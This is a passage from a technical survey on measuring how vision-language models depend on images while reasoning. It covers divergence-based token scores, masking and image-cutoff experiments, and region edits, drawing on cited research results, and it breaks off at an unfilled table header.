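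These experiments also don't show whether different masks select the same tokens. Two masks could give similar accuracy even if they select very different tokens, because any set that contains enough useful tokens might improve training. Accuracy could also differ between masks that select nearly the same tokens, either because of the few tokens that differ or because of ordinary variation between runs.

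You could test whether the choice of mask changes which tokens are selected by scoring the same responses with each mask and comparing the selected sets. The result would depend heavily on the cut-off. In a 300-token response, Huang and colleagues' 40% rule keeps 120 tokens, and two unrelated rankings would share 48 of them on average. Suppose two masks agree perfectly on the ten highest-scoring tokens but rank the others independently. They would share about 52 of the 120, barely more than chance, even though they agree on the tokens that hold most of the score. It would therefore be best to report the overlap at several cut-offs. For random masks, the overlap between two draws from the same masking method would provide a ceiling, since a different method is unlikely to match the first more closely than two draws from the first match each other.

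### How the comparison formula affects the ranking

The KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences gave similar accuracy after training, but they can rank individual positions differently. For example, at the earlier position, the model gives "radii" a probability of 0.9 with the diagram and 0.5 without it, and "chords" is the only alternative. At a second position, the probability of "radii" is also 0.9 with the diagram but 0.9999 without it.

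| Probability of "radii" with and without the diagram | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.37 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 0.9 and 0.9999 | 0.60 nats | 0.04 nats |

KL ranks the second position highest because the diagram makes "chords" a thousand times more likely there. Jensen–Shannon ranks it lowest because "chords" is still improbable and little probability has moved overall. KL is therefore better for finding places where the image makes an otherwise negligible word much more likely, and Jensen–Shannon for finding places where a large share of the probability moves.

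Jensen–Shannon divergence also limits how much a single position can contribute when a mask disrupts the model. Suppose an odd masked input lowers the probability of an ordinary word from nearly 1 to 0.0001. The KL divergence at that position is about 9.2 nats, which is about a third of the total for a 300-token response at Huang and colleagues' average of 0.09 nats per token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. This cap matters most when averaging over a whole response, because one extreme position can dominate the KL average, and less for a rule that uses only ranks.

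The drop in the written token's probability, $p_t(y_t)-q_t(y_t)$, did much worse, scoring 50.3%, which is 4.7 points below the baseline. Even a version of the method that updated the model on a random 40% of tokens, without weighting whole responses, reached 54.8%. Huang and colleagues' KL score is almost certainly a one-token estimate calculated from the same two probabilities, so the problem more likely lies in how the drop combines them.

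The two formulas can produce opposite rankings, as these three invented tokens show:

| Probability with the image | Probability with the masked input | Drop | One-token KL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 2.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 12.23 |

The drop cannot exceed the token's original probability, so it favours tokens the model was already confident about. Training on those tokens changes the model little, because the update to a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. The drop also ranks tokens that the image made less likely at the bottom, while the KL estimate tends to rank them near the top. Either difference might explain the poor result. Training with the absolute value of the drop would test the effect of the sign, and training with the logarithm of the probability ratio would test the effect of the scale.

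Whatever the cause, this result is not a good reason to avoid signed scores when reading traces. Someone checking whether the image supported the word "black" may need the sign, even if selecting training tokens by the drop makes the model worse.

### When the model reacts to the mask

A score can include the model's reaction to the mask as well as the effect of losing the image, as the earlier day-and-night example showed. For example, the model may have learned to point out that an image is blank or damaged. In fixed-response scoring, it can't write that comment, but the probability it assigns to doing so still affects the score.

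The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose masking moves a share $s$ of the probability to comments about the image, which had almost no chance of appearing before, and the other words keep their relative proportions. The score is then

$$-\ln(1-s)$$

regardless of what the response says at that point. If $s$ is only 5%, the score is 0.05 nats. That is small next to a number read from a diagram, but the scores in Cho and colleagues' sample suggest that it is enough to put a token in the top 40%. The start of a sentence is a natural place for a comment about the image, so this might be another reason why Huang and colleagues' highlighted solution includes "Since" and "Therefore". Scoring the same solution with several masks would help to test this, because a model is unlikely to react to a half-black diagram and to blocked attention in exactly the same way.

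Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that the replacement values matter separately from which image values are replaced. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to make its normal predictions differ from those it made with some image values replaced. They kept the rule for choosing which values to replace and changed only the replacements. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 55.30% with the average of the image tokens, 55.01% with noise and 53.87% with the average of the text tokens, compared with 53.88% for the baseline.

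So the text average removed the whole benefit of the method. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of text and image representations, and they argue that noise does worse than the image average because it is outside the range of inputs the model normally receives. The support for the second claim is weak, because noise scored only 0.29 points below the image average. The image average is also an unusual input, since it lies at the centre of the image tokens' values and lacks the variation that distinguishes them. These are again accuracies after training, so they don't measure how much of any token's score came from a reaction to the replacement.

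Tang and colleagues looked at the effect on answers. They took 200 examples from each of nine benchmarks and found 906 that the model answered correctly with the original image. They then altered those images in three ways:

| Altered image | Answer became wrong | Answer stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Random mask | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| PatchSwap | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The same mask therefore had different effects on different examples. Tang and colleagues warn that neither a wrong answer nor a correct one proves how the model used the image. The model may answer wrongly because the alteration removed evidence or because it introduced artefacts. It may answer correctly because the alteration missed the relevant part, because the evidence was still available elsewhere, or because the model could guess from the question.

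PatchSwap preserves much of the original picture and its style, yet it caused almost as many wrong answers as a completely black image. This may be because it often destroys the detail the question is about, or because it creates false details. For example, if it copies a label reading 60° onto the wrong corner of a triangle, the model may answer incorrectly because of that label. Some correct answers may also become wrong just through random sampling, so measuring how many changes are due to the alteration requires running the model a second time on the original image.

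The three alterations may also affect different examples, even though the rates are similar. With 67.8% wrong under one alteration and 61.8% under another, between 29.6% and 61.8% of the examples could be wrong under both. Likewise, two masks can give a trace similar average token scores but identify different words as dependent on the image.

Cho and colleagues' test with written facts is still the best evidence that the highest scores are mostly not reactions to a strange input. But it covered only the top 3% of tokens in each response, so it is much weaker evidence about the lower scores that a 40% rule also includes. Even a slight reaction to the mask could affect the ranking of those tokens.

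### Subtracting sensitivity to small changes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, address a related problem, which is that some predictions change whenever the image changes at all. They score each response twice. The first score, $S_t$, is the usual KL divergence with a heavily corrupted image, such as one with random black patches. The second, $S'_t$, is the KL divergence with an image to which they have added a tiny amount of random noise, too little to change what it shows. They combine the two into a measure they call robust visual dependency:

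$$R_t=S_t\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{S'_t}{S_t+\eta}\right)$$

The constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. If it is very small, the formula reduces to $S_t - S'_t$, with negative results set to zero. A token with $S_t=2.1$ and $S'_t=0.1$ then scores about 2.0, while one with $S_t=2.1$ and $S'_t=1.5$ scores about 0.6.

Li, Li and colleagues applied both perturbations to responses that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for MathVerse problems. Most tokens scored below 0.1 on both measures. A substantial group of the tokens that depended strongly on the image also reacted strongly to the tiny noise, and they call these "brittle anchors". The tokens they want to reinforce, which depend strongly on the image but react little to the noise, formed a narrower group. This suggests that selecting tokens by a high visual dependency score alone can pick out positions where the prediction is merely unstable.

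Training with the control gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 61.2% without it. The gain was 2.1 points on Geometry3K but only 0.2 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions. Li, Li and colleagues say that leaving the control out increases hallucination, but the comparison measures only accuracy. Like the mask experiments, it shows that one method trained a better model but does not directly test whether the remaining tokens are the ones a person would call visual.

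The control also can't detect a reaction to the mask. In the day-and-night example, using a black image instead of no image raised the score for "day" from 0.20 to 1.99 nats. Adding a little noise to a daytime photograph would hardly change the prediction, so $S'_t$ would be close to zero and the robust score would stay near 1.99. The subtraction removes instability near the original image, but this error comes from the black image.

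The control can also remove tokens that do depend on the image. If a label is faint enough to be read as either 50° or 60°, a small amount of noise might change which number the model predicts. The control would then lower the token's score even though the model is reading the label. That may be desirable in training, where reinforcing a fragile reading could do harm. It is a drawback when looking for perception errors, because they are likely where labels are faint.

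The extra run has a cost too, and would probably add about another 10% to training time.

### Better reference predictions

The simplest way to reduce the effect of chance in random patch masking is to draw several mask patterns and average the results. With four independent draws, the chance that the patch with the 50° label stays visible every time falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 16. Four draws would add roughly 40% to training time, which is a lot, but the extra computation may be acceptable for someone analysing a few hundred finished traces.

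You also have to decide whether to average the scores or the masked predictions. Suppose the original run gives "50" a probability of 0.97, and the masked run gives it 0.97 when the label is visible and 0.10 when it is not. If the two cases are equally common, the average of the scores is 1.05 nats. Averaging the masked predictions first gives a probability of 0.535 and a score of only 0.50 nats. The first method, which never gives a lower score than the second, measures the average effect of one masking pattern, while the second measures how far the original prediction is from the average masked prediction. Neither method removes a problem that all the masks share. If all four masks use black squares, for example, any effect of the black squares themselves can remain in both scores.

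Using another real image, such as a diagram from a different geometry problem, avoids the strange appearance of a mask but introduces conflicting facts. Averaging over many plausible diagrams, as described earlier, would reduce that problem but would require one pass per diagram and a way to find diagrams that fit the text. PatchSwap is a compromise that needs no second image, but it can also introduce false information.

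If none of these is practical, you can at least report the scores for two or three masks with different side effects, such as a grey canvas and blocked attention. Tokens that score high with both are unlikely to do so because of a quirk of either mask. Using the lowest score for each token can hide real dependence on the image. In the day-and-night example, the lower score was misleading for the night-time photograph, and the higher score was misleading for the daytime one. When masks disagree strongly, the disagreement is the useful result, and a person has to look at what each masked input showed.

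Comparisons between masks should account for how much image information each mask leaves. A word that scores high with a grey canvas and low with blur may depend on a large shape, which blur preserves and a grey canvas removes.

You can also measure how the model reacts to the mask itself by giving it problems that the text states completely, each with an irrelevant picture attached, and scoring its responses in the usual way. Few words should depend on the picture, so the scores mostly reflect the reaction to the mask. If 99% of them are below 0.1 nats, for example, 0.1 could serve as a threshold for that model and mask. This would give the fixed cut-off in nats that percentage-based rules lack, and it takes only one extra batch of responses. The threshold could still be too low for real diagram problems. A question that begins "As shown in the figure" conflicts with a blank image, so the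 model may react more strongly to the mask.

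## Cutting off the image partway through the reasoning

All the masks described so far hide the image before the model has processed anything that follows it. Other experiments remove the image only after the model has read the question and started its response. If accuracy holds up, the model didn't need further access to the image to finish the response. It must be using the words it has already written or the hidden states it computed while the image was visible.

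### What the cut leaves in place

When a transformer generates text, it stores vectors for every position and layer in a key-value cache, so later positions can attend to them without recomputing them. To cut off the image after 100 response tokens, you can delete the image tokens from this cache or block attention to them. The stored vectors for the question and the first 100 response tokens don't change, so they keep any information they hold about the image. The masked pass used to compute the visual dependency score removes that information too, because it recomputes those vectors without the image.

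A token can therefore score high even though the model didn't need to look at the image again. Suppose the hidden states of the question already contain a 50° label from the diagram. The model gives "50" a probability of 0.97 normally, 0.95 if we cut off the image just before that word, and 0.10 with the masked input. If $c_t$ is the next-token distribution after the cut, the score splits into two parts:

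$$S_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,c_t)+\sum_w p_t(w)\ln\frac{c_t(w)}{q_t(w)}$$

The first part is the effect of losing fresh access, and the second is the further effect of losing the stored information. Here they are 0.005 and about 2.10 nats, so almost all of the score comes from stored information. The second part is not itself a KL divergence and can be negative.

Results from Salazar and colleagues show the same contrast. On questions about where one object is relative to another in natural images, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 85.1% with the image and 26.4% without it. The last position of the prompt predicts the one-word answer, and blocking only that position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points. The researchers did not compute visual dependency scores, but the 59-point drop without the image means many answer words would have scored high.

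They also tested whether the model could answer from the question's hidden states alone. They gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a run with the real image. The model still ranked the correct answer first for 94.9% of the relation questions on natural images. One-word answers are a favourable case, though, because the question tells the model exactly what to look for. A long solution may need facts that the question never mentions.

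### Cutting by time

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, ran an early version of this experiment on long reasoning traces. They let QVQ-72B-Preview solve problems from the MathVista benchmark, cut each trace at one of eight points, and had the model finish it without the image. They left out the 30.9% of problems that the model could solve from the text alone. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when they removed it halfway. Removing it early could lower accuracy by about 20 points.

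Sun and colleagues cleared the cache at the cut, so the model had to recompute its hidden states from the text, and only the written words could carry information from the image into the second half. The 2.2-point loss is therefore good evidence that the text written by the halfway point usually contains most of what the model needs. It is weaker evidence about how the model reasons after that, since the model may have already written the answer by then and use the rest of the trace to check it.

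Attention weights are consistent with this. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, found that attention to the image is strongest in a short window at the start of a response and then decays. They concluded that the model encodes the image into its hidden states early and reasons mostly from text afterwards. But a fall in attention doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the attention that remains.

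Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested this by deleting the image tokens from the cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 response tokens. Unlike Sun's group, they kept the stored states for the text. They tried eight models on four image benchmarks and concluded that the loss becomes minimal at around 200 tokens. These are some of their accuracies:

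| Model and benchmark | No cut | 50 tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.30% | 64.60% | 69.89% | 71.67% | 71.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.56% | 27.90% | 35.49% | 45.98% | 47.54% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, HallusionBench | 70.56% | 69.40% | 70.35% | 70.56% | 70.56% |

The recovery in the last row is misleading. A cut at 200 tokens has no effect on a response that ends after 150. Sammani and Deligiannis report how much of the prompt each cut removed, counting zero for responses that had already ended or that were longer with the cut than without it. For InternVL-3.5-8B on HallusionBench, that figure is 0.00% at 200 tokens. Most responses had probably finished by then, so the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether late reasoning needs the image.

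On LogicVista, a logical reasoning benchmark, many responses from Qwen3-VL-32B were still running at 300 tokens. Cutting off the image at that point removed 28.2% of the prompt on average, so it affected at least 28.2% of the responses. Overall accuracy fell by 4.0 points. If the responses that had already ended kept the same answers, accuracy on the affected ones fell by between 4 and 14 points. So the loss seems to fade by 200 tokens partly because responses end, and it doesn't fade completely where they continue. Qwen3-VL-2B lost only 1.6 points on LogicVista at 200 tokens, although many of its responses were still running too, so the size of the loss also depends on the model.

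### Cutting by what the model has written

Cutting off the image after a fixed number of tokens can interrupt responses at very different stages of a solution. After 64 tokens, one response may have listed every object it needs to count while another is still restating the question. Osaka and colleagues therefore chose the cutoff point based on the content of each response, in a paper first titled *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*.

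Their main task had two turns. Qwen2.5-VL-32B received a scene of coloured shapes and was asked, for example, which quarter contained the only red triangle. The researchers supplied the correct reply, then asked how many blue objects were in the same quarter. That quarter always held two objects besides the triangle, so the model needed to know their colours to answer, and the first reply had not mentioned them.

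Accuracy fell by 16.7 points across 96 responses when they blocked attention to the image just before the model wrote the first of these colours. They found no loss across 85 responses when they instead waited until the response had stated enough to determine the count, though they could easily have missed a loss of a few points with so few responses. The difference also held on the images that reached both stages.

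The effect of cutting off the image at a given token position depended on what the response had already stated. Of the 100 responses where the image was cut off after 64 tokens, those that had already stated the necessary colours gave 42 correct answers both with and without the cut. Among those that had stated nothing useful, correct answers fell from 27 to 23. When the question's words could not attend to the image either, no response had stated the necessary colours by that point, and correct answers among those that had stated nothing useful fell from 62 to 29.

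Some of this loss could be a reaction to the cut rather than a lack of information. In 43 of the 67 errors in that last condition, the model answered that the object from the first question was the only one present, as though it treated blocked objects as absent. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they replaced the stored image tokens with those from a scene with a different correct count, leaving the stored text states unchanged. Making this swap before the model had written the colours moved its answers towards the new scene's count, but making it afterwards produced no observed increase in answers matching that count. Recolouring an irrelevant object lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

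So the model reads the image again when it is about to write a colour, even though the hidden states of the question and earlier words are intact. In this task, a high visual dependency score on the first mention of a colour would probably reflect the model reading the image at that point. The experiment doesn't prove that writing the colours makes the image dispensable, because the model may also have settled on a count internally by the time it has listed two objects.

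However, when the model had to give the count immediately, preventing the answer from attending to the image had no observed effect, as long as the question's words could still attend to it. The model had no written steps to rely on, so the information must have come from stored hidden states. With step-by-step answers to similar questions, blocking the image from the start of the response lowered the score by 24 to 28 points. The question's hidden states may be enough to produce a count but not to list each object with its colour.

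The same contrast appeared on TallyQA, where the task is to count objects in photographs, but the loss for step-by-step answers had faded by 32 tokens. InternVL3-14B also showed the contrast on synthetic scenes. Osaka's group ran the tests based on response content only on synthetic scenes with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so it is unclear how well their results apply to geometry proofs, where a solver may return to the diagram many times.

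### Cutting by layer

You can also keep the image in the lower layers and remove it from the upper ones, so that text positions can collect image information only in the lower layers. Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, for the whole run. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 72.30% with the image in every layer, and 73.05%, 70.52% and 52.13% after the three removals. On LogicVista it was 50.89% with the image in every layer, and 47.54%, 39.96% and 26.12% after the removals. The last five layers hardly use the image on WeMath, but the last ten clearly do on LogicVista.

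Osaka's group gives more specific results on which text positions need the image at which layers. For direct answers to the synthetic counting questions, the question's words needed access to the image up to about layer 44 of 64, compared with only about layer 24 for TallyQA. For step-by-step answers to the synthetic questions, blocking the response's access to the image from layer 40 upwards hurt performance about as much as blocking it at every layer. The reasoning steps therefore needed access to the image somewhere in the upper layers.

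Qin and colleagues found that blocking the image tokens in the later layers changed the next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.172 for shuffling image patches and 0.231 for blurring the image. They take the low figure as a sign that their reference prediction is free of the artefacts that altered images cause. The figure would also be low if most of the image's influence had reached the text positions before those layers. Both explanations are plausible, and these averages aren't enough to decide between them.

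A small average divergence can also add up to a large effect over a long response. If the divergence averaged 0.012 nats per token over 300 tokens, the total would be 3.6 nats, and the response would be, by geometric average, about 37 times as likely with full access to the image as with the late cut. A few positions where the model reads a crucial label could account for most of the total.

### When two routes carry the same information

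If blocking one route from the image leaves the answer unchanged, the model can do without that route, but it may still use it when it is open. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read a letter from an image. When the researchers blocked 32 attention heads that read the image at the position just before the answer, 88.2% of answers survived. When they instead blocked the image from the tokens leading up to that position, 96.4% survived. When they blocked both, only 2.6% survived.

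Either experiment alone would suggest that the route it blocked hardly mattered. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, use a formula that makes this kind of redundancy visible. If $L$ is the loss when an experimenter removes route $A$, route $B$, both or neither, the interaction is

$$I=L(A,B)-L(A)-L(B)+L(\text{neither})$$

In the letter task, blocking both routes lowered the score by 97.4 points, while blocking each one alone lowered it by 11.8 and 3.6 points. The interaction is therefore 82 points, which means each route can almost fully replace the other.

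Chen and colleagues applied the formula to conversations about an image, with the stored image tokens as one route and the stored tokens of the assistant's earlier replies as the other. The replies could replace the image for facts they had stated, but not reliably for other facts, which agrees with the synthetic counting results. However, the stored states of a reply contain its words and any image information the model added while writing them, so removing those states removes both.

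### Low scores late in a trace

Visual dependency scores will often be low late in a trace. A low score means that the prediction barely changes when the masked pass removes both fresh access to the image and the image information stored in the hidden states, so the question and the words so far were probably enough to make it. In this respect, a low score is stronger evidence than a harmless cut, after which the hidden states could still have supplied the missing information.

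A low-scoring step may still depend on a label that the model read much earlier, as in the halved-angle example. A low score late in a trace also doesn't mean that removing the image at that point would leave accuracy unchanged, because the score covers only the steps the model wrote. If the model tried a different method after the cut, it might need a side length that doesn't appear in the original trace.

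Sun and colleagues call the decline in the image's influence "visual forgetting" and treat it as a fault. That seems right if the model misread something or failed to write down a fact it needs later. If it has already written down all the relevant facts correctly, relying on them is no worse than working from notes. The scores look the same in both cases.

The image-swap experiment by Shi and colleagues is an example of the bad case, but accuracy returned almost to normal when a user explicitly told the model to look at the image. So low dependence on the image late in a trace can also be a habit, and the model may still be able to use the image if prompted.

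A token's position explains its score poorly. If late tokens score low because the necessary facts are already in the text, a new visual fact should produce a high score wherever it appears. You could test this by comparing the first mention of one visual fact at token 50 with the first mention of another at token 400. If the later one scores just as high, the model is still taking information from the image, and the low average around it only reflects steps that don't need new visual information.

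### Separating words from hidden states

The simplest way to separate the two carriers is to combine the designs of Sun's and Sammani's groups. Both conditions would use the same traces, stopped at the same points, with the image removed from then on. One condition would keep the stored states for the question and the words so far, while the other would recompute those states from the same words without the image. The model would then finish each trace several times in each condition. Because the words are identical, any difference in accuracy beyond sampling noise would come from the states. The existing figures can't provide this comparison because the two groups used different models, problems and stopping points.

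Osaka and colleagues' replay of a fixed 64-token prefix is a similar test, but it varied only the question's access to the image. The prefix had access to the image in both conditions, so the replay didn't test the states of the written reasoning as a whole.

Recomputing states without the image could cause the same reactions as any other mask. A second experiment avoids this by using two real diagrams, for example one showing an angle of 50° and the other 60°. The model sees one of the diagrams while processing a prefix that states either value. The experiment then keeps the stored states, blocks the image, and lets the model halve the angle.

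| Angle in the words | Angle in the diagram | Result if words carry it | Result if hidden states carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 50° | 25° | 25° |
| 50° | 60° | 25° | 30° |
| 60° | 50° | 30° | 25° |
| 60° | 60° | 30° | 30° |

The two rows where the words and the diagram disagree distinguish between the explanations, but they are unnatural because the model has to continue from a statement that contradicts the diagram. It would help to add a prefix that doesn't mention the angle. If the model still halves the right number after the image is cut off, that number could only have come from the hidden states.

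For individual tokens, you could calculate $c_t$ alongside the masked prediction $q_t$. This takes one extra pass over the finished response, in which each position attends to the stored text states from the original run but not to the image. Each score then splits into the two parts given earlier. If "50" keeps nearly all of its 2.10 nats in the second part, the model had stored the label before it wrote the number. If most of the score moves to the first part, the model was reading the diagram as it wrote the number.

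## Masking or editing parts of the image

A high visual dependency score at "50" shows that the model's prediction depends on the diagram, but not which part. The model might have read the label on the angle or estimated the angle from the drawing. To tell these apart, you have to hide only the label. Several groups have run such experiments on photographs, X-rays, driving videos and advertisements. Hiding any part of an image can disturb a model, so these experiments are only informative if they also hide a part that shouldn't matter.

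### Evidence regions and matched regions

*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds this comparison into a test named Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement. The test starts from a box around an object that the question is probably about, called the evidence region. It replaces the image tokens in the box with the average of the neighbouring tokens and measures how much less likely the response $y$ becomes:

$$s(\Omega)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid I_{\setminus\Omega},x)$$

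Here $\Omega$ is the region and $I_{\setminus\Omega}$ is the image without its content. The test then repeats this with three boxes of the same area elsewhere in the image, and combines the results into a margin:

$$m=\tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}})-\mu}{\sigma+\eta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three other drops, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The tanh function keeps the margin between −1 and 1. A positive margin means that losing the evidence region hurt the response more than losing the same area elsewhere.

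The margin doesn't measure how large the effect is. If the evidence region causes a drop of 0.6 and the other three cause drops of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the margin is almost exactly 1. If the evidence region causes a drop of 2.5 and the others cause drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the margin is below 0.8, because the 3.0 inflates the standard deviation.

On 500 counting questions, removing the evidence region lowered the log-likelihood by 2.57 on average, compared with 0.64 for the matched regions. Removing the evidence region caused the larger drop in only 63.4% of these questions, so a minority of very large drops must account for much of the difference in means. On questions about whether an object is present, it caused the larger drop in 55.0%.

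These percentages are better than they look, because one value from a skewed distribution usually falls below the average of three others. If all four drops came from the same exponential distribution, for example, the drop for the evidence region would exceed the average of the other three only 42% of the time. In a control with a blank image, it did so 40.4% of the time on counting questions and 44.8% on presence questions.

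Another control used a box around a random object as the evidence region. Across seven types of question, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. This is good evidence that the test responds to what is in the box, not just to the loss of some image tokens. The evidence that it tolerates badly placed boxes is weaker, because it comes from only 41 questions. When *Evidence-RL* shifted the boxes by 20% of the image's shorter side, the margin rose from 0.386 to 0.532, but the increase is probably noise.

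*Evidence-RL* criticises whole-image methods, including Huang and colleagues', for measuring only "coarse visual dependence". It wrongly describes Huang and colleagues' score as derived from attention, but the criticism doesn't depend on that mistake. Suppose a model answers that a car has four wheels. It may have counted them, or it may have recognised a car and assumed the usual number. Hiding the whole picture could produce a high score at "four" in both cases, whereas hiding only the wheels would mainly affect a model that had counted them.

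Whole-image methods need no region labels, so you can black out a geometry diagram or a chart without knowing where the evidence is. *Evidence-RL* needs no per-question labels, but it does need object boxes, which it took from the annotations of COCO photographs. A box around an object may also miss the evidence for a particular question. You can therefore use whole-image scores to find image-dependent tokens in far more kinds of material, then use a region test to show what some of them depend on.

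### Anatomical regions in chest X-rays

The chest X-ray study by Xiong and colleagues avoids the need for boxes on each new image because every chest has roughly the same layout. They took 11 predefined regions from an existing chest X-ray dataset, including each lung, the outline of the heart and each collarbone. To find them in a new X-ray, they matched it to a normal one with known regions, then refined the outlines with a segmentation model. They blacked out the box around each region $c$ in turn and rescored the original response:

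$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;\ln p_t(y_t)-\ln q^{(c)}_t(y_t)\big)$$

where $q^{(c)}_t$ is the next-token distribution with region $c$ hidden. The region with the largest total is taken as the evidence for the response.

To check the results, the researchers needed cases where they knew which part of the image the model had used. They asked six models whether an X-ray showed a given finding, such as an enlarged heart, and kept the correct answers. An image editor then removed the finding from the area that experts had marked. They kept a case only if this edit changed the model's answer and editing the rest of the image did not. About 1.5% to 20% of questions remained, depending on the model and dataset, so the results apply to unusually clear cases.

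On the direct yes-or-no questions from one of the three datasets, the selected region overlapped the experts' area by 54.3%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The best of 11 existing methods reached 39.2%. On a dataset with much smaller marked areas, the overlap was only 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for the best existing method. Overlap is necessarily low when the selected region is a whole lung and the marked area is a small nodule.

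Xiong and colleagues also compared the selected region with a box of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 when they hid the selected region and 0.57 when they hid the other box. They conclude that the effect is specific to the region, but the comparison is biased toward that result because they selected the region for causing the largest drop among the candidates. Even if every region mattered equally, the largest of many noisy drops would usually exceed the drop from a single control box. It would be fairer to place as many boxes at random as there were candidates and use the one with the largest drop. The overlap with the experts' areas is better evidence, because the selection did not use those areas.

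The formula can also overstate dependence on the image in long responses. It counts drops in probability but ignores rises, so random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. The method classifies a response as depending on no region if every $\Delta_c$ is at most 0.29, but an average drop of just 0.0015 per token exceeds that threshold over 200 tokens. Xiong and colleagues found that models nearly always depended on some region when they reasoned step by step, and suggested that reasoning encourages models to use the anatomy. The greater length of those responses could explain at least part of that finding.

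### When hiding anything changes the response

In some experiments, masking an irrelevant part of the image has almost as much effect as masking the evidence, even though it should have little effect.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tests whether training a model to write "what if" reasoning about accidents makes it attend to their causes. The models take a driving video and decide whether to stop, slow down or keep going. In the frames before a collision, Oh and Lee masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background. People changed their decisions most often when they could not see the cause, and much less often with the other two masks.

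The models showed almost no such difference. Averaged over 16 trained versions of five models, the decision changed in 43.8% of cases when the cause was masked, 43.5% for an irrelevant object and 43.8% for background. A few versions were slightly more selective. For example, one version of InternVL2-2B changed 40.8% of its decisions when the cause was masked, 36.7% for an irrelevant object and 38.5% for background. Training on "what if" reasoning did not make the models consistently more selective.

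It is less clear that the models ignore causes. The comparison has no second run on the unmasked video, so we don't know how many decisions change from sampling alone. If sampling changes 40% of them, each mask adds only about four points, and a real difference between masks could be hard to see. Comparing decisions also misses smaller effects, since the probability of stopping can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the choice. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

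*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect image regions to individual reasoning steps. Its method, Contrastive Region Masking, blacks out a region that human annotators had marked as important and has the model reason again from the beginning. It then uses a text-similarity model to compare the old and new steps, and counts a trace as disrupted if any step has changed substantially. The researchers applied the method to 1,611 images, many of them advertisements, and repeated the test by masking random regions.

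| Model | Trace disrupted, marked region | Trace disrupted, random region | Answer changed, marked region | Answer changed, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 92.8% | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.1% | 79.0% | 58.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 75.7% | 55.4% |

The disruption figures are nearly identical for marked and random regions, so they are not evidence that reasoning steps depend on the marked regions. This is probably because models word their reasoning differently each time. If each step in a 12-step trace has a 20% chance of looking different after a rerun, 93% of traces will count as disrupted even when the image is unchanged. Fixed-response scoring avoids this problem because the words stay the same.

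Hiding the marked region changed the answer more often than hiding a random one, by 10 to 32 percentage points. But hiding a random region also changed the answer often, which suggests that many of the changes come from rewording, sampling or the black box itself.

A model can mistake a black mask for a new object. In one of Chaturvedi and colleagues' examples, an advertisement shows a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda that is using a laptop. When they blacked out the panda, the model's output described the black rectangle as a television that the boy was watching.

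### Edits that keep the image natural

Wang and colleagues try to avoid such accidents by changing one detail of the picture and leaving the rest alone. They have GPT-4o change one detail in a question, such as "red" to "green". A segmentation tool outlines the matching part of the photograph, and an image editor repaints only that part. They make separate edits to objects, attributes such as colour, and relations between objects. They checked the results by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something else.

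Editing an image can separate the effects of different facts about the same region, such as an object's color and its type. Suppose a trace begins "The red car". Blacking out the car could produce high scores at both "red" and "car". If you repaint the car green, the probability of "red" might fall from 0.95 to 0.02, a score of about 3.5 nats, while "car" should score close to zero. As with any contradictory image, the score for "red" includes the effect of adding green as well as removing red.

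Wang and colleagues used their edits to study the models' internals rather than to score traces. They kept only the cases where an edit changed the model's one-word answer, then restored the original internal vectors layer by layer to see where the original answer returned. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, they found that information about objects mattered mostly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations mostly in layers 9 to 15. Because they excluded cases where the answer stayed the same, their results don't measure how often such edits change the answer.

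Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured this for objects. They used photographs from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is present, and selected questions where the answer was yes. They then blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out its whole bounding box, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. This is how often the models still answered yes:

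| Model | Original | Pixels blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
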